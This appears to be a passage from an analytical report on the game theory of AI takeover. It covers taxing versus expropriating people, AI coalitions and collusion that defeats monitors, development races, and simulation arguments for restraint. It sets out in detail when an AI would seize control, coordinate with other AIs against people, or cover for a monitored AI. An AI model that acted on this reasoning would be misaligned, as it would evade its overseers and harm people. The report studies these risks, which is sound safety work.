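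Moving helps people only if the rival AI takes less. Thompson suggests it might take less because it has less use for zinc or is more benevolent, but the case doesn't guarantee this. People also lose this protection if the AIs collude or if one becomes much stronger than the rest.

### Why a monopolist might tax instead of stealing everything

The third case is a single AI that people can neither punish nor escape. Thompson bases his analysis on the economist Mancur Olson's theory of dictatorship.

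In the 1920s, the warlords who controlled much of China taxed people heavily and kept much of the money. Yet most people under one warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang, apparently preferred him to the roving bandits his army suppressed. Olson (1993) explains why in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*. When roving bandits take everything and leave, people have little reason to produce anything worth stealing. A "stationary bandit", who controls a territory and expects to stay, collects more over time by taking only a regular share, so that people still have a reason to work.

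A stationary bandit also gains from protecting the people he robs. If he takes a third of all income, he will keep spending on roads or policing as long as another dollar spent raises total income by at least three dollars. Olson calls this stake in a society's output an encompassing interest. He compares the ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, not to a wolf that preys on elk. (The comparison is less comforting if one remembers why ranchers keep cattle.)

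The same self-interest makes the ruler take as much as he profitably can. Suppose people would produce 100 if he didn't tax them, and each percentage point of tax lowers output by 1. A tax of 50% then raises 25, while a tax of 80% raises only 16. The ruler chooses 50%, which leaves people with 25.

To apply this to an AI, Thompson compares taxing people forever with taking everything at once. The letters now have new meanings. S is what the AI gets in the period when it first takes everything. In each later period it gets only s, because people have less reason to produce. T is the tax it could collect in every period instead. The AI prefers taxing if

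T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ)

which is the same as

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right-hand side is what the AI gives up now by taxing instead of stealing. The left-hand side is what it loses later by stealing, discounted for its impatience. If S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, the AI taxes when δ is at least 60/90, or about 0.67.

An AI might also limit its own power. Rulers have sometimes accepted limits on what they could take so that their subjects would invest more, and Thompson thinks an AI could do the same with a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share. If a cap raised production enough to increase the AI's tax revenue from 40 to 45, the discount factor it needed would fall to about 0.61. But people would have to trust the cap before they invested, and nobody could enforce it.

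This kind of taxation is not cooperation, because people get nothing in return and have no say. Thompson himself calls taxing a kind of theft. He also applies the argument to slavery. A patient AI that enslaved people would give them food, healthcare and education if that increased what it could extract from them, and would have no reason to torture them if torture lowered their output. People would survive, and some might live tolerably, but they would have lost control as completely as if the AI had taken everything.

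In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen questions whether even human rulers fit Olson's assumption that a stationary bandit behaves like a profit-maximiser. He gives Stalin and Mao as examples of real stationary bandits. An AI that single-mindedly wanted paperclips might fit the assumption better than they did, but one that wanted something other than output from people, such as their obedience or their absence, would not fit it at all.

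### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything from people, perhaps because many other AIs have competing claims on the same zinc. It has no future tax revenue to protect, so it will steal any surplus it finds.

People can respond to the threat of theft by not producing a surplus. If they make only enough zinc for their own needs, the AI has little to steal. It can then ignore them and use its time elsewhere, or pay them in advance to produce more. Thompson adapts this idea from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

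Suppose buying zinc from people is worth 60 to the AI and ignoring them is worth 45. The AI has to wait for the zinc after paying, so it multiplies the 60 by a discount factor β. It pays in advance if 60β is at least 45, or β is at least 0.75. People deliver the zinc because the AI would otherwise take what little they have.

People don't need to organise this kind of withholding, because anyone who produced a surplus on their own would lose it. A strike, by contrast, can collapse when individual workers gain by breaking it.

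The AI in this case can only steal from people, trade with them or ignore them, but a real one might force them to work. A gunman who finds an empty barn can order the farmer to fill it. Thompson might reply that the AI has only one chance to take anything and can't stay to supervise. But it stays long enough to collect the zinc it has paid for, and to seize people's belongings if they don't deliver. If it can threaten to seize them after paying, it could presumably do so without paying.

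Thompson also assumes that people who produce almost nothing have almost nothing worth taking, but they would still be living on land that the AI might want to use.

### What happens if machines can replace people

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people cannot punish the AI, they have nowhere to go, and the AI is impatient. The strongest objection is that a patient AI might also take everything if it could replace people with machines.

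In the tax example, the AI gets only 10 per period after stealing everything, because people then have little reason to produce. But the AI could put its own machines in the mines. The more those machines produce, net of their cost, the larger s becomes.

| What the AI gets per period after taking everything (s) | Discount factor needed for taxing |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.86 |
| 39 | 0.98 |
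| 40 or more | No discount factor is enough |

If the machines yield 60 per period, an AI that takes everything gets 100 instead of 40 in the first period and 60 instead of 40 in every later one, so it does better however patient it is. Thompson's condition can hold only if s is smaller than T, which he assumes when he sets out the payoffs.

People would have some protection until the machines were finished. A patient AI might tax them moderately for years because it needed their output, then take everything when it no longer did. People could infer very little from its earlier restraint about what it would do once the machines were ready.

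Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for instance by polluting. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that the worse the harm, the more reason they would have to pay. But people might own nothing that the AI wants and can't take, however strong their reason to pay.

Like Salib and Goldstein, Thompson expects people to remain useful because an AI would do better to leave some work to them. Its computing power might be worth more in nanomachine design or interstellar engineering than in making zinc.

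### Comparative advantage and trading with ants

This argument rests on the economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the principle with two imaginary countries, then argues that it won't save people.

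| | Hours to make 10 hotdogs | Hours to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 |

Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania only 45. Freedonia gains even though it makes hotdogs faster than Sylvania does, because its advantage in making buns is larger.

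Katja Grace (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, makes a related argument by asking why people don't trade with ants. She thinks ants could do useful work for us, contrary to the usual answer that they are too weak and stupid to have anything we would buy. They could clean the insides of pipes, find leaks, chase other insects off crops and carry glue into tiny cracks. We can't get most of this work by force, because force only lets us kill the ants and take their dirt and crumbs.

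Ants would also be cheap. Grace estimates that a colony of a million eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 if it were sugar. She guesses that such a colony could clean a small cafeteria's floor for $5 a day, though ants have less of an advantage there than inside a pipe.

Grace attributes the lack of trade between people and ants to poor communication. People can't explain a job to an ant or promise it a reward, and an ant may not have the memory to keep an agreement for five minutes. People and AIs can talk to each other, so this obstacle would not apply. Even people with no useful skills could agree to get out of an AI's way, which might take the AI less effort than removing them.

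Grace concedes that people may at some point be less useful to AIs than ants could be to us, because ants can do many things that we can't, whereas an advanced AI might eventually do everything that people do. She argues only that this need not happen at the same time as AIs become very powerful. Her essay is a good reply to the claim that weak creatures must be useless, but it leaves open how long people would stay useful.

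Yudkowsky does not discuss Grace's essay, but he argues generally against the hope that people could survive by trading. He points out that horses went to glue factories after cars arrived, even though they could still pull things. A horse's work may be worth less than the hay it eats. The theory of comparative advantage assumes that both sides' labour continues to exist, so it doesn't guarantee that the weaker side can earn enough to live on.

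Suppose a person's best work is worth 5 a day to an AI, and keeping that person alive costs 20 a day. The AI may be willing to pay up to 5, but it will not pay 20. If the AI could also earn 30 a day by covering the person's land with solar panels, leaving the person alone would cost it 30 a day, even if the person grew their own food and asked for no wage.

Yudkowsky makes the same point about sunlight. Earth receives about 0.0000000454% of the Sun's light, so an AI capturing all of it would lose almost nothing by leaving us our share. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has about $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it but would have no reason to pay unless he wanted to. People could offer something in return, but they would have to use that sunlight to produce more of what the AI values than the AI could itself, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could.

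The theory of comparative advantage also assumes that each side can refuse to trade. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* illustrates this with Ricardo's original example, in which England and Portugal trade cloth and wine. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, he would still want the Portuguese to do the work they were relatively good at, but he wouldn't have to pay them for it. Horses couldn't refuse to work either. In repeated-game terms, each of Ricardo's countries has a security level equal to what it could produce alone, while a conquered country's may be zero.

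Yudkowsky notes that Europeans did not always gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land. The discussion *Comparative advantage and AI* includes the objection that colonists and Native Americans traded far more than people often assume. Both can be true, since a powerful group can trade with people for years and later take their land.

*AGI will not make labor worthless* takes a more hopeful view, arguing that people are far from perfect substitutes for AIs, so they could specialise, trade with AIs and become more productive as the number of AIs grew. People would also own much of the wealth that automation created. This is a reasonable prediction for an economy in which AIs respect property, but a dominant AI might not respect it. Even if it did, *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains that comparative advantage only determines who should do which job and does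 not guarantee that the job pays enough.

Trade or taxation alone keeps people safe only if an AI gets more from them than it could get from their land and resources without them (T > s in Thompson's notation). This may well be true of early AIs, which would depend on people to run power stations, mines and chip factories. It becomes less likely as robots take over that work, and the AI would have a reason to build those robots.

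### Why patience has opposite effects in two models

Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient, because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. He finds this reassuring because he thinks a patient AI would tax people instead of taking everything. In Saklakov's model, however, patience makes an AI more willing to confront the people who could shut it down.

Patience discourages theft in Thompson's model but encourages confrontation in Saklakov's, because a patient agent gives more weight to later results. Thompson's AI gains immediately by stealing and loses later, when people produce less. In Saklakov's model, confrontation brings the AI losses immediately and benefits later, when nobody can shut it down.

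Both models can be true of the same AI at different times. Saklakov's AI is still under human control, whereas Thompson's monopolist has already escaped it. Concern for the next thousand years might lead an AI to seize control and then to tax people at a rate they could survive.

Insecurity can have the same effect as impatience. Olson argues that a ruler who expects to lose power soon will confiscate anything worth more than the taxes it would yield in the time he has left. Suppose Thompson's AI has a discount factor of 0.9 and a 30% chance each period of losing its territory permanently. It then values the next period at 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 of this one, which is below the 0.67 it would need to prefer taxing. A threat to remove a dominant AI could therefore make it take more while it still can, unless the threat is strong enough to stop it from taking anything.

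Some researchers want to train AIs to care only about the near future, so that they have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because an impatient AI that was already strong enough to take whatever it wanted would take everything at once. An AI that people can still control has little reason to begin a difficult takeover if it cares only about the next few minutes, so the warning applies only if the AI gains control in some other way, for example because people gradually hand over their power stations and armies to it.

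## How several powerful agents change the choice

People would probably hand those power stations and armies to many AIs, and each would have to predict what the others will do. The other AIs can make a grab for power less likely to succeed, as when Thompson's competing AIs limited one another's thefts. They can also make it more urgent if an AI expects one of them to strike first, or more likely to succeed if they join in.

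### Acting alone, together or at the same time

Carlsmith uses three distinctions to sort the ways AIs might seek power.

- Power-seeking is unilateral if one AI going rogue is enough to cause the harm, and multilateral if it takes several.
- Multilateral power-seeking is coordinated if the AIs work together, and uncoordinated if they go rogue independently.
- Power-seeking is easy if an attempt is very likely to succeed. It is non-easy if success is a real possibility but far from assured, so the AI has to consider what failure would cost it.

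If an AI assigned to check another AI's work approves a plan it recognises as a grab for power, the two are coordinating, even if they never exchange a message and each only predicts what the other will do. In an uncoordinated case, company A's model goes rogue, people ask company B's model to help stop it, and company B's model then goes rogue for its own reasons.

A takeover by several AIs requires more to go wrong than a takeover by one. Several AIs have to be misaligned at the same time. If they coordinate, they must be able to work together and must prefer this to an agreement with people. If they don't coordinate, they must all go rogue so close together that people can't deal with one before the next acts.

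If a takeover needs several AIs to cooperate, how much protection this gives depends on whether the AIs tend to be misaligned together. Suppose it needs three AIs, and each has a 10% chance of being misaligned. The chance that all three are misaligned is 0.1% if those chances are independent, but close to 10% if the three are copies of one model. Carlsmith expects models from different companies to fall in between, because companies use partly similar training methods.

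### When a tenth of everything is enough

The forum post *Defect or Cooperate* examines the choice facing an AI called Clippy, which wants to turn as much matter as possible into paperclips. Clippy is one of ten roughly equal AIs loose on the internet. If they all cooperate, each eventually gets a tenth of everything. If Clippy tries to seize everything and fails, the others destroy it and it gets nothing.

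Let f be Clippy's chance of seizing everything if it tries, and g its chance of receiving its tenth if it cooperates. The chance g is below 1 because another AI might seize everything first. Cooperating is worth 0.1g and trying to seize everything is worth f, so Clippy cooperates only if g is at least ten times f.

The size of the prize does not affect the choice, because Clippy compares fractions of it. The post puts about 10^30 years of paperclip existence at stake in the solar system and 10^40 in the Milky Way, but a tenth is the same fraction of both. A risk-averse Clippy, however, would accept a lower g.

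The nine other AIs form a "posse" that hunts down any AI that breaks ranks. The post considers three levels of effectiveness.

| Posse's chance of stopping a grab | Clippy's chance of seizing everything (f) | Clippy's chance of getting its tenth (g) | Value of cooperating | Value of grabbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.099 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

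These values of g amount to assuming that exactly one other AI will make an attempt. In the middle row, that assumption makes grabbing better than cooperating. If Clippy were sure that nobody else would try, both options would be worth 0.1.

Fear of the others can lead an AI to try to seize everything even when it would otherwise do better by cooperating. Suppose each AI has a 7% chance of succeeding. If Clippy expects the others to behave, cooperating is worth 0.1 and it cooperates. If it expects all nine others to try sooner or later, the chance that they all fail is 0.93⁹, or about 0.52. Cooperating is then worth only 0.052, so Clippy does better to move before they do. Under these assumptions, an AI whose chance of success is below about 6% cooperates whatever it expects of the others, and one whose chance is above 10% tries to seize everything regardless. In between, the AIs keep cooperating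 only as long as they expect each other to.

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a similarly abrupt collapse in earlier work by Moon and Conitzer, where players on a social network hear about each other's defections and can punish them. As conditions gradually change, the largest group that can sustain cooperation suddenly shrinks from everyone to no one.

A commenter on the forum post objected that it gives no clear account of how anyone would kill an AI. This is a serious gap, because an AI that had hidden copies of itself might survive a failed power grab and so have much less reason to fear the posse. On the post's account, Clippy would also cooperate only until the AIs can leave Earth, because a posse can't reach them after they have set off for different stars.

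The ten AIs in this example divide everything among themselves and leave nothing for people. People do better only if some of the AIs want them to. In one scenario from the post, Clippy is surrounded by AIs friendly to humanity. They offer to let it keep making paperclips if it accepts a new restriction against harming people, and Clippy might agree if it thought it would lose a fight.

### Coalitions against people

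AIs might work together because they share long-term goals, or because they have different goals but make a deal that serves them all. Copies of one model are more likely to share goals, though Carlsmith notes that even copies could be selfish, with each wanting power for itself.

Suppose three AIs with different goals each value controlling everything at 1, a failed takeover at 0, and the resources they get by working for people at 0.2. Alone, each has a 10% chance of taking over, so none of them tries. Together they have a 90% chance, and they agree to divide the winnings equally. Each then expects 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3 from rebelling, which is better than 0.2, so they stop working for people and rebel together.

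Sharing also makes each AI harder to tempt. If an AI could keep everything, a 20% chance of success would be enough for it to give up its 0.2. If it will get only a third, it needs a 60% chance.

The figure of 0.3 holds only if the winners keep their agreement. If they later fight on equal terms and destroy a fifth of the prize, each expects 0.24 and the coalition still forms. If they destroy half, each expects 0.15 and would rather keep working for people. When the fight is unequal, less destruction is enough to stop the coalition from forming. Suppose the strongest AI would win 60% of the time and the others 20% each, and the fight would again destroy a fifth of the prize. The strongest then expects about 0.43 from joining, but the others expect only about 0.14 and would refuse. The strongest could promise them equal shares, but they would have the same reason to doubt it as the neighbour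 who expected the farmer's sons to come home.

People can also bid against the coalition. Outbidding it for all three AIs would take more than 0.3 each, or over 0.9 in total. Winning over one AI may be cheaper. If the remaining two would have only a 30% chance of success, each would expect 0.15 from continuing, less than the 0.2 it gets for working, so both would go back to work. People could then pay one AI 0.31 for reporting the plot and leave the others at 0.2, for a total of 0.71. Each AI would have to worry that a partner had already accepted. But this works only if the AI believes that people will pay and the other two really need its help.

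AIs may have an advantage over people in making such deals, because they can read each other's code. The simplest method that Conitzer and Oesterheld describe is a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching, because the other's program would then defect. The method is fragile, because two AIs built by different companies would never match exactly.

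A sturdier program cooperates outright 1% of the time. The rest of the time, it simulates the other program and copies what it does. If two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulated programs cooperates outright. Every program in the chain then copies that choice, so both players cooperate. Nobody can run a government or a person like a program this way, so the AIs might be able to trust each other when they couldn't trust people.

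### Whether weaker parties can hold back a strong one

According to Hobbes, even the strongest have to fear others joining forces against them. In international politics, this is called balancing, and many people hope it would restrain a powerful AI.

Suppose one AI has 40% of all power, three others have 20% each, and a side's chance of winning a fight equals its share of the power involved. Against one weaker AI at a time, the strong one wins two fights in three. Against all three together, it wins only 40% of the time. But if one of the three joins it, the pair has a 60% chance of winning. The strong AI can offer that ally a good deal and still benefit, and each of the weaker AIs would prefer to let someone else fight. So the weaker AIs can balance against the strong one only if they trust each other to join the fight.

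An alliance against a dominator protects only the parties whose help its members need. A group of AIs that stops a dominator has no particular reason to look after people, and the dominator and its opponents might make a deal at people's expense.

Carlsmith hopes to avoid a single AI having a decisive strategic advantage, but this depends on help from other powerful AIs. People would then be relying on those AIs not to turn on them too, together or separately. He also expects that closely restricting a superintelligent AI would take a great deal of work by AIs almost as capable.

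Collusion can undo most of the benefit of adding more monitors. Suppose three AIs watch a fourth, and each misses a dangerous action 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it 0.1% of the time. But suppose there is a 5% chance that all three share the fourth AI's goals and would cover for it. The dangerous action then gets through at least 5% of the time, and adding more monitors of the same kind would hardly help.

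Developers could make collusion harder by using monitors with different training and incentives, and by watching the messages between them. Carlsmith also suggests using AIs that have no long-term goals, which could still do short tasks such as looking for a back door in code. Simple software and people could do some of the work too.

Clifton thinks that a single dominant AI looks less likely to lead to conflict at first sight, since there would be fewer parties to fight one another. But he doubts that the question is so simple, because scholars of international relations have argued so much over which distributions of power are safest. He also warns of commitment races, in which several AIs could rush to commit themselves to threats. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. Both therefore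 want to do it first, and if both do, they crash. Letting AIs observe each other might expose dangerous preparations early, but it would also make their commitments more effective, since a commitment only puts pressure on others if they can see it.

### Companies and states racing for a decisive lead

A company or state that expects the first advanced AI to bring a decisive lead has a similar choice. It can cooperate with its rivals by developing AI carefully, or it can try to build advanced AI first.

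*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models AI development as a race between n teams. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. Teams don't care who wins when e = 0, and losing is as bad for them as a disaster when e = 1.

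Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful team is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when

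s = μ / (en)

If this value exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. More teams and more enmity therefore make everyone less careful. A higher μ makes them more careful, because differences in capability then decide the race and cutting corners gains a team little.

The next table applies the formulas for this case and for two others, in which teams know their own capability or everyone's.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
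|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 8% | 23% |

In every row of the table, the outcome is safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have a chance of winning, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind would risk losing its lead by being careful.

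The same model also shows how confidence can make a leader more careful. Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning would be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). It prefers to let the leader win as long as

s ≤ Δ / e

With an enmity (e) of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. With a lead of 1, it can maintain complete safety. Halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead.

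In this model, a secure leader is careful because a disaster would hurt it too. But the model doesn't require the leader to share power with the teams it has beaten, so a lead that makes accidents less likely could still end with one company or state acting alone against everyone else.

### Does a shared disaster deter racing?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if a catastrophe would harm every competitor equally, whoever caused it, that harm doesn't affect their choice between racing and holding back, because it lowers the payoff from both by the same amount. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that causes each company a loss of 1,000, whichever builds the AI first. A company expects to lose 100 this way whether it races or lets its rival win. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the expected loss would be 1,000 either way, so neither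 company's choice would change.

But the harm from a catastrophe cancels out only if holding back does not reduce the danger. If a company could lower the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 5% by slowing down, it would reduce its expected loss by 50, and a larger catastrophe would give it more reason to slow down.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied a race in which slowing down can help. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from a pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady, slower rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Neither firm cares about harm to anyone else.

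Suppose profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% a year if both keep pace with safety research. If racing carries a constant disaster risk of more than 5% a year, both firms would be better off pacing together. They may still not do so, since each might gain by pulling ahead. Fudenberg and Koh looked for equilibria in which each firm's choice depends only on the two firms' current capabilities and the state of safety research. At low risk, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria. At high risk, pacing is an equilibrium but racing is not. A firm with a lead may pause while its rival catches up.

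A simpler calculation in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives the same three regions. Two players who always develop safely earn 59 each. If only one player is unsafe, that player earns 121.6 if no disaster occurs, and the safe player earns 5.4. If both are unsafe, each earns 68 without a disaster. Only unsafe play is stable when the risk of disaster is below about 51%, and only safe play is stable when it is above about 92%. Between those levels, each player's best choice is to match the other. It takes a very high risk to deter these players, even though the disaster in this calculation ruins only unsafe players.

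Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. The longer a firm can keep a new model secret, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, more information usually made the race more dangerous. The teams in that model make one choice and can't react to what they learn, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see a rival speed up and do the same. Openness is therefore more useful when firms can respond to each other over time.

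### Anthropic's conditions for a pause

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the AI company Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, made the commitment depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. This commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors can show that they have contained the risk and Anthropic can't yet match them.

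Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's view that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This reasoning is similar to that of the race model, in which a leader can put more effort into safety when its lead is larger.

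The policy sets a minimum, however, and in April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. In November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Anthropic took these steps voluntarily, without waiting for an agreement with competitors, so a company can hold back somewhat even in a race, although six weeks is a small concession compared with giving up the lead.

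In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that competition can also make companies safer. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become more interested in the practice. He thinks a leading company has more of this influence, but acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He rejects a full pause, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

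Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and that the United States' lead over China is much shorter than that. He wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race. Amodei and Lifland both think a lead can provide time for safety work, but they disagree about how much time is needed, and so about whether any existing lead is long enough.

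### Simulators

An agent strong enough to defeat every rival it knows of might still keep cooperating because of parties it can't see. For instance, it might suspect that someone built its whole world as a simulation to see how it would behave.

Suppose an AI has a 95% chance of success if it tries to take control. It values control at 1, cooperating with people at 0.6, and failure at 0. It thinks there is a 30% chance that it is in a simulation whose creator will shut it down if it tries to take over, but will give it something worth 1 if it doesn't. Trying to take over is worth 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665, and cooperating is worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.72, so the AI cooperates. If it put the chance of being in such a simulation below about 26%, it would try to take over.

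This argument works with ordinary cause and effect, because if the AI is in a simulation, its choice causes the reward or the shutdown. For the argument to apply, the AI must be able to assign a probability to being in a simulation, have some reason to think that the simulator favours restraint, and want something that the simulator can provide.

A simulator could just as well favour the opposite behaviour. Carlsmith mentions, as an exotic possibility, short-sighted AIs that help another AI take over because they suspect they are in a simulation that will reward them for it. If an AI thought both kinds of simulator were equally likely and gave equal rewards and punishments, their effects would cancel out. The argument is more practical when the simulators are human developers, who can build realistic tests that an AI may be unable to tell from real opportunities.

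### Similar reasoners and distant civilisations

Another argument for restraint applies when agents reason alike. Suppose an AI plays the one-shot prisoner's dilemma from the beginning of the report against a near-copy of itself. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Let q be the probability that the copy makes the same choice as the AI. The AI expects 3q if it cooperates and q + 5(1 − q) if it defects, so cooperating looks better when q is above 5/7, or about 0.71.

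Whether this is a good reason to cooperate depends on the theory of rational choice. According to evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the action that would be the best news about the outcome. Cooperating is good news because it indicates that the copy has probably cooperated too. Under causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its action causes. The AI's choice doesn't affect the copy's, and the AI gets more by defecting whatever the copy does, so it should defect. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that philosophers have disputed which theory is right since Robert Nozick pointed out the conflict in 1969.

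Evidential cooperation in large worlds extends this reasoning to civilisations too far apart to meet or communicate. If the universe is large enough, it may contain many agents who reason similarly about whether to help strangers. An agent's decision to help is then evidence that others have decided to help too.

Suppose an AI can give up 10 units of what it wants to provide something that a distant civilisation values, and the civilisation can do the AI a favour worth 30 units, though the AI will never know whether the civilisation did so. On the evidential view, helping is worthwhile if it raises the AI's probability of receiving the favour by more than 1/3, since 30 × 1/3 = 10. On the causal view, the AI gives up 10 units and gets nothing for it.

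This would restrain an AI on Earth only if the AI cares about what happens in places it can never reach. A paperclip maximiser that counts every paperclip in the universe would care, but an AI that only wants a high score on its own computer wouldn't. The AI must also be able to guess what the distant agents want. And enough of those agents must want it to treat weaker creatures well. Otherwise, it could do its part by building whatever else they value and still take over the Earth. The AI might treat people as it wants stronger agents elsewhere to treat AIs with its own values, but those agents are in a very different position from its own, so it is less clear that their choices would match the AI's.

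How real AIs would reason is also uncertain. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite work in which one common learning method produced behaviour closer to causal decision theory, and other work where different methods produced evidential behaviour. They say that philosophy offers little guidance on how to deliberately build either kind of agent.

An AI that reasons evidentially might be more dangerous to people in one respect. If a copy of the AI were monitoring it, each could take its own willingness to collude as evidence that the other was willing too. They could then work together against people without communicating, even if each were selfish and neither could punish the other for backing out.

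## When the agent's confidence is mistaken

An AI that counts on a copy's help may be wrong about the copy, people's defences or its own abilities. It can then apply the threshold formula perfectly to a bad estimate. The farmer who estimated a 95% chance of success when the true chance was 40% chose correctly given that estimate.

A choice is rational given an agent's beliefs if it has the highest expected utility by the agent's own estimates, even if the evidence doesn't support those estimates. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether language models choose rationally in this sense and whether their estimates are well supported. They offered each model nine programming contracts, one after another. A model earned $1 if it accepted a contract and solved the task, lost $1 if it accepted and failed, and got nothing if it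 declined. In the notation of the threshold formula, S = 1, F = −1 and K = 0, so a risk-neutral model should accept any contract that it has more than a 50% chance of solving.

The researchers chose the contracts so that each model could solve about half of them. Every model's decisions were roughly rational given its own estimates, but the estimates were too high, so the models accepted contracts they would fail. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour as it kept failing, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts. It made money mainly because it became more cautious, and it got no better at telling which tasks it could solve.

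An AI could therefore attempt a hopeless takeover without being reckless or bad at reasoning.

### Why the chosen plan looks better than it is

Agents usually compare several plans and pick the one that looks best, which tends to make them overconfident even if their estimates are right on average.

Suppose an AI is considering ten ways to take control, each with a true success probability of 0.5. Its estimates have independent random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15, so about two thirds of them fall between 0.35 and 0.65. The largest of ten such errors is, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above zero. The best-looking plan therefore appears to have a success probability of about

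0.5 + 1.54 × 0.15 ≈ 0.73

Suppose success is worth 100 to the AI, cooperation 60 and failure 0. The AI then stops cooperating if it estimates its chance of success at more than 0.6. When it does so, it expects 73 but gets 50 on average, 10 less than it would have got by cooperating. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

| Plans compared | Average estimate for the best-looking plan | Chance that at least one plan appears to pass 0.6 |
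|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.58 | 44% |
| 5 | 0.67 | 77% |
| 10 | 0.73 | 95% |
| 100 | 0.88 | Almost 100% |

The last column also applies to separate AIs that each judge a single plan. If ten AIs each have even odds of success and the same threshold for acting, there is a 95% chance that at least one will overestimate its odds by enough to act.

Carlsmith expects a very capable AI to have many routes to power. Having many routes helps if the AI can try another after one fails. If it gets only one attempt and the routes are about equally good, having more of them makes it more confident without making it more likely to succeed.

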